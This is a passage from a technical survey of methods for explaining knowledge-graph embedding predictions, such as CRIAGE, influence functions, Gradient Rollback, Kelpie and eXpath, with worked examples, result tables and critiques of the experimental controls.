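The next step is to find o* − o. At the end of training, the loss is at a minimum, so the pulls of all the facts on Joe's embedding cancel out. Let z′ be the vector for the subject and relation of the deleted fact, and φ the sigmoid of that fact's score. Under binary cross-entropy, the fact pulled Joe's embedding towards z′ with strength 1 − φ. Deleting the fact leaves the other pulls unbalanced, so the embedding moves away from z′.

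How far Joe moves depends on how steeply the loss rises around the old position. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures this curvature. The deleted fact itself supplied the part φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ, which has to come out. A first-order expansion, which treats the gradient as a straight line near the old position, then gives

0 ≈ (1 − φ)z′ + (H − φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ)(o* − o)

Solving for o* − o and multiplying by z gives the estimated change in score:

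−(1 − φ) z · (H − φ(1 − φ)z′z′ᵀ)⁻¹ z′

For example, let Ann be (0.5, 0.5) and works_with be (1.2, 0.8), so that z′ is (0.6, 0.4). The fact (Ann, works_with, Joe) scores 0.68, which makes φ about 0.66. For simplicity, let H be the identity matrix, so the loss curves equally in every direction. Joe then moves from (1.0, 0.2) to about (0.77, 0.05), and the target's score falls by 0.21, from 0.84 to 0.63.

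The removal formula that Pezeshkpour and colleagues print gives a different answer, a fall of about 0.17, to 0.67. It has a plus sign inside the inverse where the derivation above has a minus. The plus is correct for adding a fact, which adds curvature, but for removal they changed only the sign in front of the formula. With an identity Hessian, their version divides 0.188 by 1.116 instead of 0.884.

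This discrepancy matters less in a large graph, where Joe's Hessian would normally sum contributions from many facts and synthetic negatives. Removing one contribution would hardly change the Hessian, so the two versions would nearly agree. The two versions differ most for an object with few facts, where a single deletion can also do the most damage. The sign inside the inverse could therefore change the order of closely matched candidates, but it does not normally turn a supporting fact into an opposing one.

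A fact that the model already scores with near certainty contributes almost no gradient at the end of training, so CRIAGE, through the factor 1 − φ, gives it little influence. An analyst who picked the neighbouring fact with the highest score would therefore probably miss the most influential one.

### Influence functions and a check against retraining

Influence functions drop the assumption that only the object moves. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into machine learning in 2017 to explain the predictions of black-box models. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on triple x, which records how that loss responds to a small change in each number of the model. The estimated influence of x on the target is

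g(target) · H⁻¹ g(x)

Here H covers every parameter in the model. From right to left, g(x) is the fact's pull on the embeddings, which disappears when the fact is removed, H⁻¹ converts the loss of that pull into a shift in the embeddings, and g(target) converts the shift into a change in the target's loss.

DistMult with 200 numbers per embedding has about 3 million parameters on FB15k-237, so the full Hessian H would have nearly 9 trillion entries. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid storing it by estimating the product H⁻¹ g(target) from samples of the training data. Each target's estimate takes the equivalent of one pass through the training data, but they can reuse it for every candidate fact. They also add a damping term to H, because the loss of an embedding model is not convex and H may have no inverse. CRIAGE needs only a small matrix for one object, but that matrix may also have no inverse.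 Pezeshkpour and colleagues state that it is invertible in practice, but Bhardwaj and colleagues could not run CRIAGE on ConvE because the matrix was not invertible.

To check the estimates, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used two graphs small enough that they could retrain the model after each deletion. Nations has 14 entities and 1,592 training triples, and Kinship has 104 entities and 4,006 training triples. They picked ten random targets, deleted each neighbouring fact in turn, retrained, and ranked the facts by the true change in the target's score. The table compares this ranking with the estimated ones using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

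| Method | Nations | Kinship |
|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Influence functions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Influence functions without the Hessian | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Score of the neighbouring fact | −0.01 | 0.01 |

CRIAGE loses little accuracy by letting only the object's embedding change. A fact's own score is useless for estimating its influence on the prediction, as the factor 1 − φ would suggest. Leaving out the Hessian makes the estimates much less accurate on Nations, where many facts constrain each entity's embedding.

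This is good evidence that the approximation works, but only for small, dense graphs and embeddings of ten numbers. Influence functions ran out of memory with longer embeddings. Their running time also grew with the square of the number of entities, while CRIAGE's hardly changed. Neither method has had a comparable test against exact retraining of every neighbour on a realistic graph.

### Rules behind the influential facts

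A list of influential facts explains one prediction at a time. To describe a model's habits, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the most influential fact for each prediction on YAGO3-10, a graph of people, places and organisations, and looked for recurring patterns. In one example, the target is that Princess Henriette is a parent of Violante Bavaria, and the most influential fact is that Ferdinand Maria is Violante's father. The connection is that Henriette and Ferdinand were married. Written as a rule, with a for Henriette, c for Ferdinand and b for Violante, the pattern is

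isMarriedTo(a, c) and hasChild(c, b) ⇒ hasChild(a, b)

The researchers kept two-step patterns of this kind that appeared more than 90% of the time. DistMult and ConvE shared four, including the marriage rule and the rule that if place A is in place B and B is in C, then A is in C. Both models also inferred a person's birthplace from the location of an organisation the person was affiliated with.

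Other patterns appeared in only one model. DistMult inferred a person's birthplace from the location of the team they played for. ConvE inferred that people graduated from the same university as their adviser, and that a place located in one region was also located in a neighbouring region. The rule about neighbours is geographically false, so an operator would want to know that a model relied on it. An attacker would also want to know, because the rule suggests which facts to alter.

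These rules have some independent support. Yang and colleagues had earlier extracted four rules for YAGO3-10 from DistMult's relation embeddings, and CRIAGE also produced all four for DistMult. Their method does not work on ConvE, so ConvE's rules have no such support. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also did not compare the patterns with those around randomly chosen neighbours, so some of the rules may describe what is common in YAGO3-10 more than what the models use. They call their work a preliminary step.

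### Similarity as a substitute for influence

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether much simpler calculations could identify the same facts. Gradient similarity compares g(target) with g(x) directly, using the dot product, Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Two triples with similar gradients push the embeddings in similar directions during training, so removing one from training should weaken the model's prediction of the other. The dot product is the influence function without the Hessian, which is the version that did so badly on Nations.

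Instance similarity compares how the model represents the two triples, without using any information about how it was trained. For DistMult, each triple's representation is the list of products sᵢrᵢoᵢ that the model adds up. The target (Sam, allied_with, Joe) has the products (0.80, 0.04), and (Ann, works_with, Joe) has (0.60, 0.08). Their dot product is 0.48, their Euclidean distance is 0.20 and their cosine is 0.997, so they are nearly identical by cosine. Rescaling the coordinates does not affect the comparison, because the products stay the same.

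Unlike the cosine, the dot product increases with the size of a fact's embeddings. A fact with the products (3.0, 3.0) has a dot product of 2.52 with the target, five times Ann's, simply because its numbers are large. Its cosine is only 0.74. Under the dot product, facts with large embeddings can therefore rank above more relevant ones.

Instance similarity assumes that a model has probably learned similar things from triples it represents in similar ways. It doesn't really estimate influence, because it doesn't calculate what would happen if a fact were absent. Its advantage is speed. The table shows how long Bhardwaj and colleagues took to choose facts for 100 DistMult targets.

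| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Instance similarity | 0.06 to 0.29 s | 0.07 to 0.34 s |
| CRIAGE | 2.2 s | 75 s |
| Gradient similarity | 7 to 9 s | 109 to 141 s |
| Gradient Rollback | 30 s | 174 s |
| Influence functions | 4,752 s | 4,750 s |

### Gradient Rollback

Lawrence and colleagues introduced Gradient Rollback, which records each triple's effect during training instead of working backwards from the finished model. Each time training processes a triple, it adjusts the embeddings of the subject, relation and object. Gradient Rollback adds up these adjustments for each triple. To estimate a triple's influence, it subtracts that triple's total from the finished embeddings and scores the target again. If (Ann, works_with, Joe) had moved Joe's embedding by (0.2, 0.1) in all, the subtraction would put Joe at (0.8, 0.1). The score of Sam and Joe would fall from 0.84 to 0.66,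 an estimated influence of 0.18.

The subtraction does not account for how the rest of training would have gone without the fact. Other facts might have moved Joe's embedding to much the same place, and then the estimate is too high. Lawrence and colleagues prove that the expected error is below a known limit on how much removing one triple can change training. This guarantee is weak because the same limit applies to the true influence, so a method that always estimated zero influence would satisfy almost the same guarantee.

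The record also takes a lot of memory because it holds three embeddings' worth of numbers for every training triple. On FB15k-237, it would be about 55 times the size of the model, because the graph has 272,115 training triples but fewer than 15,000 entities and relations. Lawrence and colleagues, though, describe the record as about the same size as the model. To keep exact totals, the program must process one triple at a time, which slows training.

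Lawrence and colleagues deleted the fact that Gradient Rollback ranked as most influential for each model's top prediction, then retrained the model from scratch. On FB15k-237 with DistMult, the prediction's probability fell in 77% of cases, compared with 59% when they deleted a random neighbouring fact. But the top prediction changed in only 38% of cases, hardly more than the 35% for random deletions. With ComplEx, it changed in 65% of cases, slightly fewer than the 69% for random deletions.

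These models were unusually unstable because the researchers trained them for only one pass through the data to limit the computation needed for retraining. Even with every random seed fixed, removing one arbitrary fact often changed the answer. The difference between the methods was clearer when ten facts were deleted. With DistMult, deleting the chosen facts changed the top prediction in 58% of cases, compared with 45% for random facts.

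Gradient Rollback did better than CRIAGE on Nations, where deleting the fact it chose changed the top prediction in 27% of cases, compared with 16% for CRIAGE. When Lawrence and colleagues limited Gradient Rollback to facts with the target's object, the figure was still 25%, so its wider choice of facts seems to explain little of the difference.

Some of Gradient Rollback's explanations also look sensible. For the prediction that Lycoming County uses the US dollar, it selected the fact that Delaware County does. Lawrence and colleagues point out that both counties are in Pennsylvania, but they made that connection themselves, and a county in any other state would have supported the prediction equally well.

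### Deleting the chosen facts

The largest comparison of these methods is the deletion experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. They used each method to choose one neighbouring fact for each of a model's 100 targets (15 for TransE on WN18RR), then deleted the chosen facts and retrained the model. As controls, they deleted a random neighbouring fact for each target, or a random fact from anywhere in the graph. They also included Direct-Del, a 2019 attack by Zhang and colleagues, which shifts an entity's embedding in the direction that most lowers the target's score and selects the neighbouring fact whose score falls most.

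The table gives the MRR of the targets on WN18RR after retraining. The MRR was 1.00 before retraining, so a lower value means the method found more influential facts.

| Method of choosing | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fact, anywhere | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Random neighbouring fact | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Direct-Del | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
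| CRIAGE | 0.73 | – | failed | – |
| Instance similarity, dot product | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Instance similarity, cosine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Gradient similarity, cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Influence functions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 |

On this dataset, deleting one well-chosen fact per target severely degrades the model's predictions of those targets. With DistMult, only 16% of the targets' ranks were still first after the cosine deletions, which removed at most 100 of 86,835 training triples. Deleting the same number of facts at random left the MRR at 0.97, so the damage came from the choice of facts.

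CRIAGE's formula assumes binary cross-entropy loss, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had not used, so they retrained DistMult with it. CRIAGE still lowered the MRR only to 0.67, compared with 0.12 for cosine similarity, so the training loss alone does not explain CRIAGE's weaker result.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested Gradient Rollback and found it about as weak as random deletion. That result is doubtful, because the method's inventors pointed to possible mistakes in the code used for the test. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022) left the method out of their comparison in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* after learning of these possible mistakes.

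### Why random deletions seemed to work on FB15k-237

The results on FB15k-237 looked very different. With DistMult, cosine deletions lowered the MRR to 0.56, but deleting random facts from anywhere in the graph lowered it to 0.68. The random deletions therefore caused nearly three quarters as large a drop as the cosine deletions. Removing 100 random facts out of 272,115 seems unlikely to do so much harm.

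Betz and colleagues traced much of the fall to how the experiment measured ranks. Before the attack, Bhardwaj and colleagues used the standard filtered ranking, which skips all other known answers. Afterwards, they no longer filtered out the deleted facts or the test triples that were not targets. A target could fall from first to second place because a correct answer above it now counted as wrong. In one demonstration, Betz and colleagues applied the changed filter to the original model without retraining it, and the MRR fell from 1.00 to 0.76. The actual attack lowered it further, to 0.62.

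The changed filter could also raise a method's score when it deletes a competing answer to the target's own query. If the attacker deletes (Sam, allied_with, Ann) and the model still ranks Ann above Joe, Joe loses first place because the changed filter no longer removes Ann, even if the deletion had no effect on the model. Betz and colleagues therefore kept the original filter throughout. They also averaged five runs and added a control that retrained the model on the unchanged graph. The next table gives the MRR for DistMult under both procedures.

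| Change to the graph | WN18RR: original procedure | WN18RR: corrected | FB15k-237: original procedure | FB15k-237: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only retraining | – | 0.99 | – | 0.87 |
| Random neighbouring fact | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Instance similarity, cosine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Gradient similarity, cosine | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The correction barely affects the main result on WN18RR. On FB15k-237, however, retraining on the same facts lowers the MRR to 0.87. Deleting random neighbouring facts does not lower it further, and deleting the chosen facts lowers it by only another 0.04 or 0.05.

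The remaining fall comes from retraining and from how the experimenters picked the targets. Méroué and colleagues found that two runs of a model often rank different candidates first. Since every target starts in first place, any change in its rank is a fall. Some targets also ranked first by luck in the original run. On FB15k-237, DistMult ranks the right entity first only about a quarter of the time, so many of its successes were probably narrow. In the corrected experiment, about a fifth of the targets fell from first place with no change to the graph. If the targets had started in tenth place, some would have risen, and the rises and falls would have partly cancelled out.

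Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, also found that single deletions have small effects on FB15k-237. They took 50 triples that ComplEx ranked first. After they deleted the facts CRIAGE chose and retrained the model, 48 of the 50 were still first and the MRR was 0.97. Three other methods of choosing a single fact left between 39 and 43 in first place, with MRRs of 0.88 to 0.93.

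This experiment had no control that retrained the model without deleting any facts. But 48 targets still ranked first after the CRIAGE deletions, so retraining alone cannot have displaced many. Betz and colleagues saw a much larger effect from retraining with the same model and dataset, so the size of the effect probably depends on the training settings. Anyone who repeats a deletion experiment needs to measure it again.

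### Reversed facts and supporting facts

On WN18RR, cosine similarity takes a fraction of a second and does as well as influence functions, which take over an hour, apparently because many of the targets have one very obvious supporting fact. Betz and colleagues found that the typical target resembles (breakable, relatedForm, break), for which the training data also contains (break, relatedForm, breakable). Dettmers and colleagues had built WN18RR to remove inverse relations, but these reversed pairs remained because a symmetric relation is its own inverse. The pairs are even more common among the targets because each target had to rank first in both subject and object prediction.

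Instance similarity measured by cosine is almost certain to find a reversed fact in DistMult. Swapping subject and object leaves every product sᵢrᵢoᵢ the same, so the cosine between the target and its reverse is 1, the highest possible value. The same holds in ComplEx for a relation with no imaginary part. With the dot product, a fact with larger values can score higher than the reversed one. This would explain why the dot product left DistMult's MRR at 0.89 while the cosine lowered it to 0.25.

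It would also explain the failure on ConvE, which passes the subject through a neural network but not the object, so a triple and its reverse have different representations. In the corrected experiment, deletions chosen by cosine similarity left ConvE's MRR at 0.98, while random neighbouring deletions lowered it to 0.90 and those chosen by gradient similarity lowered it to 0.17. A reversed fact involves the same three embeddings as the target, so both gradients apply to the same embedding values even if the model represents the triples differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that ConvE's representations come from a deeper network than those of the other models.

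The success of low-compute similarity measures on WN18RR is therefore not evidence that they measure influence in general. The experiment required each method to find only the single most important fact, which was often the target with its subject and object swapped. Ranking all the neighbours correctly is harder, and the gradient dot product failed to do so on Nations. FB15k-237 does little to settle the question because the best and worst methods perform so similarly there. Betz and colleagues also did not include influence functions in their corrected experiment.

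TransE relies on a different kind of fact. For 13 of its 15 targets on WN18RR, the most similar neighbour had the same relation as the target, usually a hierarchical one. For example, the fact that A has B as a part would support the prediction that B has C as a part. Fifteen targets are too few to tell which method works best on this model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the sparsity of WN18RR. The controls fit this explanation, since deleting a random neighbouring fact does some harm on WN18RR and none on FB15k-237. But the number of neighbours is only a rough guide to how many facts support a given prediction. For example, a bank customer with a thousand recorded payments might have only one payment that connects him to Joe.

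Betz and colleagues give an example of such support from FB15k-237, where the target is the fact that the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro has Japanese nationality. The graph records that she was born in Tokyo, that Tokyo is in Japan, that she lives in Tokyo, and that she is a Japanese voice actor. Deleting her birthplace will probably not change the prediction, because the other facts still support it. By deleting one fact after another, Betz and colleagues found that many targets in this dataset had several strong pieces of evidence.

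This redundancy makes a prediction harder to attack, but it also makes influence harder to interpret. If either of two facts is enough to support a prediction, deleting only one changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero even though the prediction needs at least one of them. An investigator who tested Sawashiro's facts one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

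## Explaining a prediction by sets of facts, paths and rules

An analyst has to delete several facts together to detect redundant support for a prediction. Suppose the graph records that Barack Obama was president of the USA and a member of the 109th US Congress, and that either fact is enough for the model to predict his nationality. The prediction then changes only if both facts are deleted.

However, there are far more sets than facts. Twenty facts about Obama make 6,195 different sets of up to four. At 15 minutes per training run, the time Lawrence and colleagues give for FB15k-237, testing them all would take about two months. An entity with 300 facts has more than 330 million sets of exactly four. A practical method has to choose which sets to test and estimate their effects without retraining the whole model.

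### How Kelpie searches for a set of facts

*Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) introduced Kelpie, a method that works with any model based on embeddings. To explain a prediction, Kelpie considers only training facts about the entity the model was given, which is the subject of the triple if the model predicted the object, and vice versa.

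Kelpie first narrows the facts about the subject to the 20 that look most promising. Each fact links the subject to another entity, and Kelpie keeps the facts whose other entity is the fewest steps from the predicted object. It ignores the direction of the arrows and the predicted triple itself when counting steps. For the prediction that Obama's nationality is the USA, the fact that he was president of the USA has distance 0 because it names the USA. His birth in Honolulu has distance 1 because Honolulu is in the USA. Bill Gates's support for him has distance 2 because Gates was born in Seattle, which is in the USA.

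Kelpie then combines these facts into sets of up to four. It estimates the effect of each fact alone and provisionally scores each larger set by the average effect of its members. Starting with pairs, it tests the sets of each size in descending order of this score and returns the first one whose estimated effect passes a threshold. As the tested sets get weaker, Kelpie becomes more likely to move on to the next size. If no set passes, it returns the best one it found.

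To estimate a set's effect, Kelpie adds a substitute for the subject, called a mimic, to the trained model. The mimic starts with a random embedding, and training adjusts only that embedding. Kelpie trains one mimic of Sam on all his facts and another on all except the set under test. If Joe ranks first with the first mimic and seventh with the second, the set's effect is six ranks. Comparing two mimics, rather than one mimic with the original Sam, cancels some of the random variation from training a new embedding.

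CRIAGE also assumes that only one embedding changes, but it calculates the change with a formula for deleting a single fact. Kelpie trains the new embedding, so it can remove several facts together. Neither method accounts for how the other embeddings would change if the whole model were retrained.

Kelpie's provisional score is least useful when facts are completely redundant. If either of Obama's two facts is enough to keep the USA in first place, removing just one has no effect, so the pair's provisional score is zero. Kelpie may still test the pair, but only after pairs whose members have some effect individually. Rossi and colleagues found that provisional scores usually agree with tested ones, so such cases may be uncommon.

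They also tried to replace this search with SHAP, a general explanation method that divides the credit for a prediction among the facts using Shapley values from game theory. A Shapley value averages a fact's effect over all the orders in which the facts could be added. Each of Obama's two facts makes the difference in half the orders, so each would get half the credit instead of none. But SHAP needed hundreds of thousands of tests to explain a prediction, while Kelpie needed dozens or hundreds.

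### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Rossi and colleagues define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training facts about the subject whose removal changes the model's top answer. One of their examples is the prediction that the town of Penarth is located in Wales. Single-fact methods chose the fact that Penarth is in South Wales, but deleting it and retraining the model left the prediction unchanged. Kelpie chose that fact and two others, that Penarth is in Glamorgan and that it is in the Vale of Glamorgan. Deleting all three changed the answer.

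A sufficient explanation is the smallest set of the subject's facts that, when added to other entities, makes the model give the same answer for them. For the prediction that the actor Utpal Dutt has Indian nationality, Kelpie chose the facts that he lived in Kolkata, believed in Hinduism and had Indian and Bengali ethnicity. Adding these facts to another person should make the model predict Indian nationality for them too. The single-fact methods chose the fact that Dutt was married, which did not have this effect.

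To find a sufficient explanation, Kelpie picks ten random entities for which the model gives a different answer and trains mimics of each, with and without the added facts. It then measures the share of the possible improvement in rank that the facts achieve. If the predicted object rises from 41st to 3rd place for one entity, it has gained 38 of a possible 40 places, or 0.95. Kelpie accepts a set of facts if its average over the ten entities exceeds 0.9.

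The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" are stronger than the tests justify. Neither of Obama's facts is necessary in the ordinary sense, because the other would be enough. Kelpie also returns the first set that passes, even if a different set of the same size would have worked. A sufficient explanation has only passed a test that estimates its effect on ten entities, and another entity may have facts that outweigh the added ones. An attacker could still use it as a list of facts to plant to get the same prediction about someone else.

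### How well Kelpie's explanations work

Rossi and colleagues tested Kelpie with TransE, ComplEx and ConvE on five datasets. For each combination, they took 100 correct predictions, deleted the necessary explanations for all of them and retrained the model. The table shows results for two of the datasets, giving the percentage of predictions that lost first place under Kelpie, the single-fact attack Direct-Del and a version of Kelpie that could delete only one fact.

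| Model | WN18RR: Direct-Del | WN18RR: Kelpie, one fact | WN18RR: Kelpie | FB15k-237: Direct-Del | FB15k-237: Kelpie, one fact | FB15k-237: Kelpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 77% | 79% | 92% | 46% | 38% | 54% |
| ComplEx | 75% | 70% | 98% | 34% | 44% | 59% |
| ConvE | 85% | 78% | 98% | 29% | 29% | 43% |

With only one fact, Kelpie does about as well as Direct-Del. Allowing up to four facts adds between 13 and 28 percentage points, but deleting any additional facts about the subject would probably produce some of this gain. The experiment had no control that deleted the same number of facts at random, and none that retrained the model on the unchanged graph. Betz and colleagues found that retraining alone displaced about a fifth of DistMult's targets on FB15k-237, so the percentages for that dataset may be too high for all three methods.

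Rossi and colleagues partly addressed the first of these problems in a further experiment, in which they removed a random portion of each explanation and repeated the deletions with the remaining facts. The loss of first places shrank by 39% to 76%, depending on the model and dataset, so the omitted facts had contributed to the effect. However, explanations with only one fact became empty and had no effect, which raises these percentages where such explanations are common.

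For ComplEx on FB15k-237, the average necessary explanation had 3.83 facts. The maximum was four, so at least 83% of the explanations must have had four facts. Yet 41% of the predictions still ranked first after the deletions, so many of them probably had more support than Kelpie could remove.

The results for sufficient explanations varied much more. After the researchers added the chosen facts to the other entities and retrained ComplEx, the predicted object ranked first for 83% of those entities on WN18RR and 38% on FB15k-237. With TransE on YAGO3-10, the figure was 5%, so most of the explanations Kelpie offered as sufficient were not sufficient. TransE predicts poorly on that dataset and may have learned few patterns that apply to other entities.

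The explanations also showed what the models had learned from YAGO3-10. In several predictions of a footballer's birthplace, the sufficient explanation was a team the person had played for or was affiliated with. For one player born in Belgrade, the explanation was a club from Podgorica, which is now in a different country. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had already found with CRIAGE that DistMult infers birthplaces from teams, so two methods support the same conclusion. YAGO3-10 contains many facts about football and few personal details, so a model has little else to use when predicting a birthplace.

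In an independent check arranged by the database conference SIGMOD, Kondylakis, in *Reproducibility Report for ACM SIGMOD 2022 Paper*, reran ten configurations, covering five model-dataset pairs with both types of explanation, and obtained numbers similar to the published ones. Kelpie's developers had suggested this selection because the main experiments alone would have taken more than four months. The check is good evidence that the code produces the reported results, but it could not make up for the missing controls because it repeated the same procedure.

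### Grouping similar facts and adding missing ones

Kelpie's filter uses only the number of steps in the graph, so it can treat an incidental fact as equal to an informative one. *Explanation of Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs via Levelwise Filtering* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2024) gives an example in which Obama was born in Honolulu and signed Obamacare, and both are one step from the United States. The paper's extension, Kelpie++, sets the length of each step to 1 minus the similarity of the two entities it connects. The similarity is the number of classes the entities share divided by the number of classes that either belongs to. Honolulu and the United States are both places, so Honolulu counts as closer to the United States than Obamacare, which is a law.

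Kelpie++ also groups similar facts and tests each group as a unit. If Keanu Reeves acted in four cyberpunk films, the four facts become one candidate, "acted in cyberpunk films". The coarsest version groups entities by class alone. Two finer versions split a group when its members have different relations to other entities, for example when only some of them list Reeves as an actor or when the films have different distributors.

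Grouping reduces the number of effects to estimate. With ComplEx on YAGO4-20, a graph of 96,910 entities, the coarsest version cut the number of estimates for necessary explanations from 3,882 to 1,515, while the share of predictions that lost first place fell only slightly, from 65% to 62%. On DB100K, an extract of the encyclopaedic graph DBpedia, that share rose from 60% to 84% with ConvE but fell from 69% to 63% with TransE. d'Amato (2025) states in *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs* that Kelpie++ was more effective than Kelpie, but the detailed results are mixed.

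Where grouping does increase the effect, this may be because more facts are deleted. For the prediction that the actor Gabourey Sidibe is American, Kelpie returned two films and a television series, while the coarsest grouping returned six films and the series. Deleting seven facts tends to do more damage than deleting three. The new filter had few facts to remove in the smallest dataset, DB50K. With TransE, 98 of the 100 predictions there concerned subjects with fewer than 20 facts, so any filter that keeps 20 would have kept all of their facts.

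Both versions of Kelpie explain a prediction with facts that are already in the graph. In *Additive Counterfactuals for Explaining Link Predictions on Knowledge Graphs* (2024), the same three researchers observe that a graph may lack facts that would be useful in an explanation. Their method, Imagine, generates new facts about the subject and uses mimics to find the ones that would change the prediction most. These additive counterfactuals differ from Kelpie's necessary explanations, which are subtractive, and from sufficient explanations, which copy a subject's existing facts to other entities.

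Imagine generates its candidates by grouping entities and transferring relations within a group. In d'Amato's example, a group contains Milan, Rome and Paris, which are cities in either Italy or France. To explain why Milan is located in Italy, Imagine generates one candidate that Milan is a city in Italy and another, which is false, that it is a city in France. A candidate only has to resemble facts about similar entities, so someone still has to check whether it is true.

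An additive counterfactual cannot be the reason for the original prediction, because the model never trained on the added fact. It shows how the model would respond to new information, which someone planning an addition attack would also want to know. In a later paper, Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2026) note that explanations based on embeddings often do not clearly entail the prediction, and they explore adding knowledge that is absent from the graph but possibly true.

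### Paths as reasons

A path shows explicitly how facts connect the subject to the object, which a list of facts may leave the reader to work out. d'Amato explains the prediction that the drummer Nick Mason records for Capitol Records with a path of two facts: Mason belongs to Pink Floyd, and Pink Floyd records for Capitol. A parallel case supports this explanation, since Ringo Starr belongs to the Beatles and both record for Parlophone.

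CrossE, an embedding model from 2019, came with a method for finding such paths and parallel cases. Rossi and colleagues object that the method depends mainly on the graph's structure and uses the model only to discard entities and relations whose embeddings are too different. A path found this way could be good evidence for the prediction without showing how the model produced it.

*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) gives the model a larger role. It first finds all paths of up to three steps between the subject and object. It then drops the entities in the middle and keeps only the sequence of relations, so the paths through Pink Floyd and through any other band of Mason's become one relation path. This greatly reduces the number of candidates.

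Next, eXpath checks whether the model is sensitive to the relations at the two ends of each path. It borrows Kelpie's mimics for this purpose, but removes all of an entity's facts with a given relation at once. If s′ is the mimic of the subject without those facts, the relevance of the relation is

1 − f(s′, r, o)/f(s, r, o)

If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.60, for example, the relevance is 0.25. A path remains a candidate only if the relevance is positive at both ends. The formula requires positive scores. In TransE, a fall from −1 to −2 would give a relevance of −1, so that model's scores need some adjustment before the formula makes sense.

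Each remaining path becomes the condition of a rule, such as "if a person belongs to a band and the band records for a label, then the person records for that label". eXpath also uses rules about shared properties, such as "if a film's language is Japanese, its country is Japan". The confidence of a rule is the share of cases satisfying its condition for which the graph also contains the conclusion. If 40 pairs of entities satisfy a condition and the graph contains the conclusion for 30 of them, the confidence is 0.75. eXpath multiplies this by 30/(30 + 10) to get 0.56, because a rule with few confirmed cases is less reliable.

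Finally, eXpath scores each fact about the subject or object by combining the rules that use it:

1 − (1 − c₁w₁)(1 − c₂w₂)…

Here c is the confidence of a rule and w is the fact's importance within it, from 0 to 1. Two rules with c = 0.5 and w = 1 give a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so several moderate rules can count for more than one strong rule. The explanation consists of the highest-scoring facts (at most four in the main comparison with Kelpie) and the paths and rules that support them.

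In one example, the model predicts that the animated film *Porco Rosso* comes from Japan. Sun and colleagues list four supporting rules with confidences of 0.67, 0.31, 0.19 and 0.12. They state that the combined confidence exceeds 0.9, but their formula gives at most 0.84. The example still illustrates why a set of facts can work better than a single fact. Deleting the film's genre, anime, had no effect on the prediction, but deleting four facts about its language, director, writer and another genre reduced the MRR by 84%.

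Sun and colleagues compared eXpath with Kelpie on three models and four datasets, averaging the results over five retraining runs. Deleting up to four facts selected by eXpath reduced the MRR by 66% on average, compared with 59% for Kelpie. On FB15k-237, the difference was largest with ConvE (33% and 14%), while the reductions were nearly equal with ComplEx (45% and 43%). eXpath took an average of 26 seconds per prediction and Kelpie took 66.

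eXpath may do better partly because it can use facts about both entities, while Kelpie uses facts about only one. In another example, from an older dataset that includes inverse relations, ComplEx predicts that Jonathan Pryce acted in the third *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. The graph has 96 facts about the film and only 32 about Pryce, and most of eXpath's four facts concern Pryce. Deleting them reduced the MRR by almost 100%, compared with 58% for Kelpie's four facts. Kelpie's best single fact was that the third film is the sequel to the second. Deleting it had no effect, because the graph also recorded the second film as the prequel to the third.

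The researchers also combined the two methods by retraining the model after each one's deletions and keeping whichever set did more damage, which raised the average reduction to 71%. But choosing the better of two noisy results would raise the average even if the methods were equally good, so the figure is weak evidence that they complement each other.

The paths in an eXpath explanation have less direct support than the facts. The researchers tested the facts by deleting them and retraining the model, but a rule's confidence comes from counting cases in the graph, not from the model. The model affects only which relation paths pass the relevance check and how much weight their facts receive. Suppose eXpath explains Sam's link to Joe by a path through a shared bank. If deleting Sam's fact about the bank and retraining weakened the prediction, that would show that the model needed the fact,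 but not that it used the whole path.

### Subgraphs and imitation models

Other methods return a subgraph, which can contain several connected paths. KE-X, by Zhao, Wan and colleagues, measures the importance of candidate facts using information entropy, a measure of uncertainty. According to Sun and colleagues, KE-X extracts a subgraph by passing messages between neighbouring entities and needs full access to the original model's parameters.

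KGExplainer, by Ma, Song and colleagues (2024), also searches for connected subgraphs as explanations. Power-Link, by Chang, Ye and colleagues, returns paths, but Sun and colleagues point out that it explains only link predictors built as graph neural networks. Power-Link can extract paths from such a network because the network computes its scores from the facts around an entity, a structure that embedding models do not have.

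According to Barile and colleagues, KGEx returns sets of facts, as Kelpie does, but relies on sampled subgraphs and on distillation, which means training a second model to reproduce the outputs of the first.

An explanation taken from an imitation of a model may not apply to the original. Suppose the original model links Sam to Joe because of a shared account, while the imitation produces the same score from a common associate. The explanation would name the associate, which is wrong for the original model. A close match between the two models' scores makes the explanation more plausible but does not rule out this error. Kelpie avoids the problem by keeping the original model and replacing only one embedding.

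### Rules that imitate the model

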